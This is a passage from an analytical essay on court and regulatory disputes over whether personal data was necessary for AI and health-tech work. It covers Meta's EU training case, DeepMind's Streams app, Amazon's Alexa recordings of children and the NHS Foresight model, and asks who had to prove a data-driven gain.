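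These are good answers for a court that had eleven days between application and judgment, but they are a weaker defence of Meta, which had been planning the training for more than a year. Meta could have tried the method on posts from people who agreed, or in another country. In September 2024 it announced that it would train on British adults' public posts, so it could have run an ablation there, comparing models trained with and without those posts on questions about British life. Meta published no such comparison. Pesch argues that the GDPR already allows companies to train and test models solely for research, which would let them gather evidence before releasing a model.

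According to Pesch's sources, the judges suggested at the hearing that Meta delay the training by two or three months, or begin with data from only one of its platforms. Meta refused, and said that using one platform was impossible. The judges made the suggestion because of the Digital Markets Act, but starting with one platform would also have provided some evidence of how much each platform's data improved the model. Meta could have trained on Facebook posts, measured the gain, and then measured what Instagram posts added.

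The lower standard of proof also helped Meta in a way that is easy to miss. The court had to reject several alternatives, and each rejection needed to be only slightly more likely right than wrong. Suppose there was a 60 percent chance that anonymised data was worse than the posts, the same chance for synthetic data, and the same for flywheel data. If these were independent, the chance that all three were worse would be

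0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 22%.

The real chances were probably higher and linked, since anything that makes real public posts valuable counts against all three substitutes. Still, a vendor can win on every alternative under this standard even when it is more likely than not that at least one is adequate.

### After Cologne

The Hamburg commissioner had been preparing to act on his own. According to press reports cited in an earlier note by Taylor Wessing (2025), he wanted to stop Meta from training on data from people in Germany for at least three more months. He dropped the plan on 27 May, citing the judgment and the need for a consistent European position, and Meta began training the same day. The Irish regulator had not prohibited the training either, but it told Meta to report in October 2025 on matters including whether its safeguards were effective and appropriate. Such a report would show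 whether the objection form worked, but not whether training on the posts had improved the model.

A second challenge failed before any court reached the question of necessity. SOMI, a Dutch foundation, applied for an urgent order on 27 June, a month after the training had started. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) rejected the application on 12 August because SOMI had known about the plan since April and had waited too long. Meta argued that asking users for consent would be disproportionate. The effort involved is an unconvincing reason, because Meta had already notified all its users by app and email that they could object. The main difficulties were probably that fewer people would agree and that Meta could not ask those who appear only in other people's photos.

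According to Pesch, Meta told the court in the same case that it would not train Llama on data from its business partners, although its privacy policy seemed to allow this, because that data was useless for training. So Meta could at least roughly sort its data by how much it would help. A regulator could reasonably ask it to do the same for old posts, or for photographs with faces in them.

Loschelder (2025), a German law firm, notes that the Cologne judgment cannot be appealed. This applies only to the urgent proceedings. The judges said they might refer the question of sensitive data, such as posts about a third person's illness, to the EU's Court of Justice if the case went to a full trial. At such a trial, Meta would also have to prove necessity to the ordinary standard of proof. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, called the urgent decision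 "unbelievable", according to heise online.

Lawyers who advise companies were much happier with the Cologne ruling. Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025) calls the reasoning convincing and warns that a blanket ban on personal data would make AI training in Europe virtually impossible. The warning may well be right, but the consumer group only wanted to stop one company from using one kind of data without consent. Freshfields makes a stronger point when it notes that many companies train on personal data without giving people a chance to object. Even Pesch says that Meta gave its users more choice than its rivals did.

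A Brazilian judge made the opposite decision in a different kind of dispute. The Straits Times' *Court orders Meta to halt training on Brazilian media content* (2026) reports that on 3 November a São Paulo court told Meta to stop collecting Brazilian news organisations' content for AI training or face a fine of one million reais a day. Press groups had complained that Meta wanted free access to their content in return for the use of its platforms, so the dispute was about bargaining power, not personal data. But the judge gave weight to the harm being "irreversible". The Cologne court recognised much the same problem and relied partly on Meta's assurance that it would leave deleted data out of future training, so that the information would gradually fade.

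### The Royal Free and DeepMind

Eight years before the Cologne case, a British regulator rejected a claim that sensitive data was necessary for testing. The Royal Free hospitals in London had given Google's AI company DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that warned doctors when a patient might have acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The transfers began in November 2015, and *New Scientist* revealed their scale the following spring.

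DeepMind was known for machine learning, but its Streams app instead used a formula that the National Health Service (NHS) had already adopted. The formula divides a patient's latest blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, by an earlier level from the past year. The app raises an alert if the ratio is at least 1.5, as when a patient's level rises from 60 to 90. The formula does not learn from data, so more patient records could not have improved it.

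The hospital said it needed the records to check that the app was clinically safe, and that this was part of patients' direct care, for which doctors can usually share records without asking. Fiona Caldicott, the national adviser on patient confidentiality, concluded that testing an app was not direct care. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, then decided in July 2017 that the hospital had broken data protection law in several ways. She was not persuaded that it had properly considered whether it needed so many records, and found that it had not shown the processing to be necessary and proportionate.

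The hospital did have an argument for testing on real records. Hospital databases contain duplicate patients, missing results and values in the wrong units, and invented records might not reproduce these faults. But it could have estimated how many records it needed. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects a share p of patients, a tester needs about

n = 3 / p

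records. For a fault that affects one patient in 10,000, that is 30,000 records. Testing on 1.6 million records makes sense only if the hospital wanted to catch faults that affect about one patient in 530,000. It might have had a reason to look for faults that rare, but it would have had to explain the reason, and why it couldn't look for them while doctors supervised the app's first months of use.

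The hospital's claim becomes stronger once the app is in use, because any patient can develop kidney injury and the app has to be able to look up anyone's earlier blood results. The Commissioner required the hospital to sign commitments, assess the privacy risks and commission an independent audit, but she did not stop Streams or impose a fine. The audit later found the hospital's use of the live app lawful. In 2024 the Court of Appeal ended a damages claim on behalf of all 1.6 million patients because it could not treat every one of them as having suffered a serious enough intrusion.

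DeepMind eventually trained a machine-learning model to predict kidney injury and published the work in *Nature* in 2019. It used de-identified records of about 700,000 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, fewer than half the number of patients whose records it had received to test a formula.

### Children's voices and Alexa

Amazon had a far better argument that its data was useful. In May 2023 the US government, on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sued the company over its voice assistant, Alexa. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them, and sometimes kept the written transcripts even then.

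Amazon said it kept the recordings to help Alexa respond to commands, let parents review what their children had said, and improve Alexa's speech recognition. The complaint did not dispute that the recordings improved speech recognition. According to the complaint, children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults', so the recordings gave Amazon a valuable database for teaching Alexa to understand children.

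The FTC treated this value as part of the problem. The children's privacy rule lets a company keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it collected it. When a child asks Alexa for a song, Amazon collects the recording to play the song, and it doesn't need to keep the recording for years to do that. Alvaro Bedoya, then a commissioner, wrote in a statement that "machine learning is not an excuse to break the law".

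Amazon could have argued that improving speech recognition was one of its purposes from the start. That would justify keeping recordings for a while, perhaps several years, since a company has to retrain its recogniser whenever it changes the underlying model. It wouldn't justify keeping them forever, because Amazon could have replaced old recordings with new ones from children whose parents agreed. A six-year-old's recordings from 2018 aren't obviously better for this purpose than another six-year-old's from 2023.

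No court decided between these arguments, because Amazon settled while denying that it had broken the law. It paid $25 million and agreed to delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings. The settlement also barred it from creating or improving its products with voice data that people had asked it to delete, but did not stop it from training on children's speech that it held lawfully. The FTC has since amended the rule to expressly prohibit companies from keeping children's personal information indefinitely.

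### Foresight and England's health records

The British dispute over Foresight concerned a model that, like Epic's, learns to predict the next event in a patient's medical history. In May 2025 researchers at University College London and King's College London announced that they were training it on de-identified NHS records of about 57 million people, nearly everyone in England. The records stayed inside a secure system run by NHS England, which manages the health service there, so training did not require giving them to a company.

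Within weeks, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that NHS England had not consulted it and asked for the work to stop. Family doctors had supplied some of the records under special legal arrangements, made during the pandemic, that allowed their use for Covid-19 research. NHS England paused the project in June.

The doctors' main objection was that records supplied for Covid research might not be permitted for training a model that might predict almost any illness. The researchers had described the pilot as limited to Covid-related work. That could justify using the records to train such a broad model, since a patient's risk from the virus depends on the rest of their health. Whether it does depends on the wording of the legal arrangements and on what the researchers planned to do with the model afterwards, so an experiment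 on the model's accuracy can't settle the question.

The researchers argued that Foresight needed data from all 57 million people because a national dataset would include the minority groups and rare diseases that smaller studies miss. The arithmetic supports them. An earlier version of Foresight, published in 2024, was trained on data from about 811,000 patients at two London NHS trusts and an American hospital. A dataset of that size would include about eight people with a disease that affects one person in 100,000, while the national one would include about 570.

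However, this argument for using the whole population also makes the purpose harder to defend, because rare diseases are a reason to build a general medical model. Covid infected millions of people in England, so a sample might work nearly as well for predicting who will become seriously ill with it. The researchers could have tested this by measuring a learning curve for Covid outcomes, as the NYU Langone team did for dementia and other conditions. If the gains had levelled off at a tenth of the population, they could have kept every patient with a rare disease and a sample of the rest, but only after getting permission for the wider purpose.

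The pause came before anyone had published a comparison of that kind. It shows that the researchers had not secured the doctors' agreement to the purpose, but it isn't evidence that the model could have worked with fewer records. Better privacy protection wouldn't have resolved the dispute, because the records were already de-identified and had never left the NHS.

### Who had to prove what

| Dispute | Who had to justify the data | What they offered | Did anyone publish a measured gain? | Outcome |
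|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Cologne | Meta, which had to show it was more likely than not that the posts were necessary | Its own account of the purpose and the alternatives | No | Training went ahead |
| Royal Free and DeepMind | The hospital | The need to test the app's safety | No, and the app had no model to train | Breach of the law, but no fine |
| Alexa | Amazon had to keep within the limit, and the government would have had to prove a breach at trial | Better speech recognition, among other reasons | No, though the government accepted that the recordings were valuable | $25 million settlement and deletion |
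| Foresight | NHS England and the researchers | Coverage of rare diseases and minority groups | No | Project paused |

Evidence that the data improved a model would have changed little in three of these cases. Streams was not a model that learned from the records. Even if Amazon had proved that children's recordings halved Alexa's errors, it would still have had no right to keep them forever. Strong evidence that more records improved Foresight would not have turned a general medical model into Covid research. A vendor that prepares only a technical case can therefore lose on the question of purpose, retention or consent before anyone considers its results.

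The size of the gain could have mattered in the Cologne case, but the standard of proof let the court decide without establishing it. A full trial might require more proof. The consumer group would still have had trouble challenging Meta's account, because only Meta had the models and the data, and the group could not train a model on any alternative it might propose.

Courts don't always give a developer's opponents the evidence they would need. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an American copyright case, authors sued over the use of their books to train Llama. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes how the court refused to order Meta to produce the raw data behind some of its fine-tuning sets. The court relied on a Meta paper that called the raw data "massive compared to the datasets actually used". Meta's researchers had written this to explain why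 they set aside millions of lower-quality examples for a smaller number of better ones. The passage helped Meta avoid disclosing the data, but it is also evidence that a developer can improve a model by using less data.

That case also produced the kind of measurement that was missing in the other disputes. Meta's expert compared models trained with and without a single book and reported that the book changed their scores on standard tests by less than 0.06 percent, which Meta called no different from noise. Meta used this to argue that an individual book had no value as training data. That is consistent with its argument in Cologne that it needed a vast pool of posts. But the book experiment shows that Meta was able to run an ablation when the result would help it in court, and it could have run one on a country's worth of posts.
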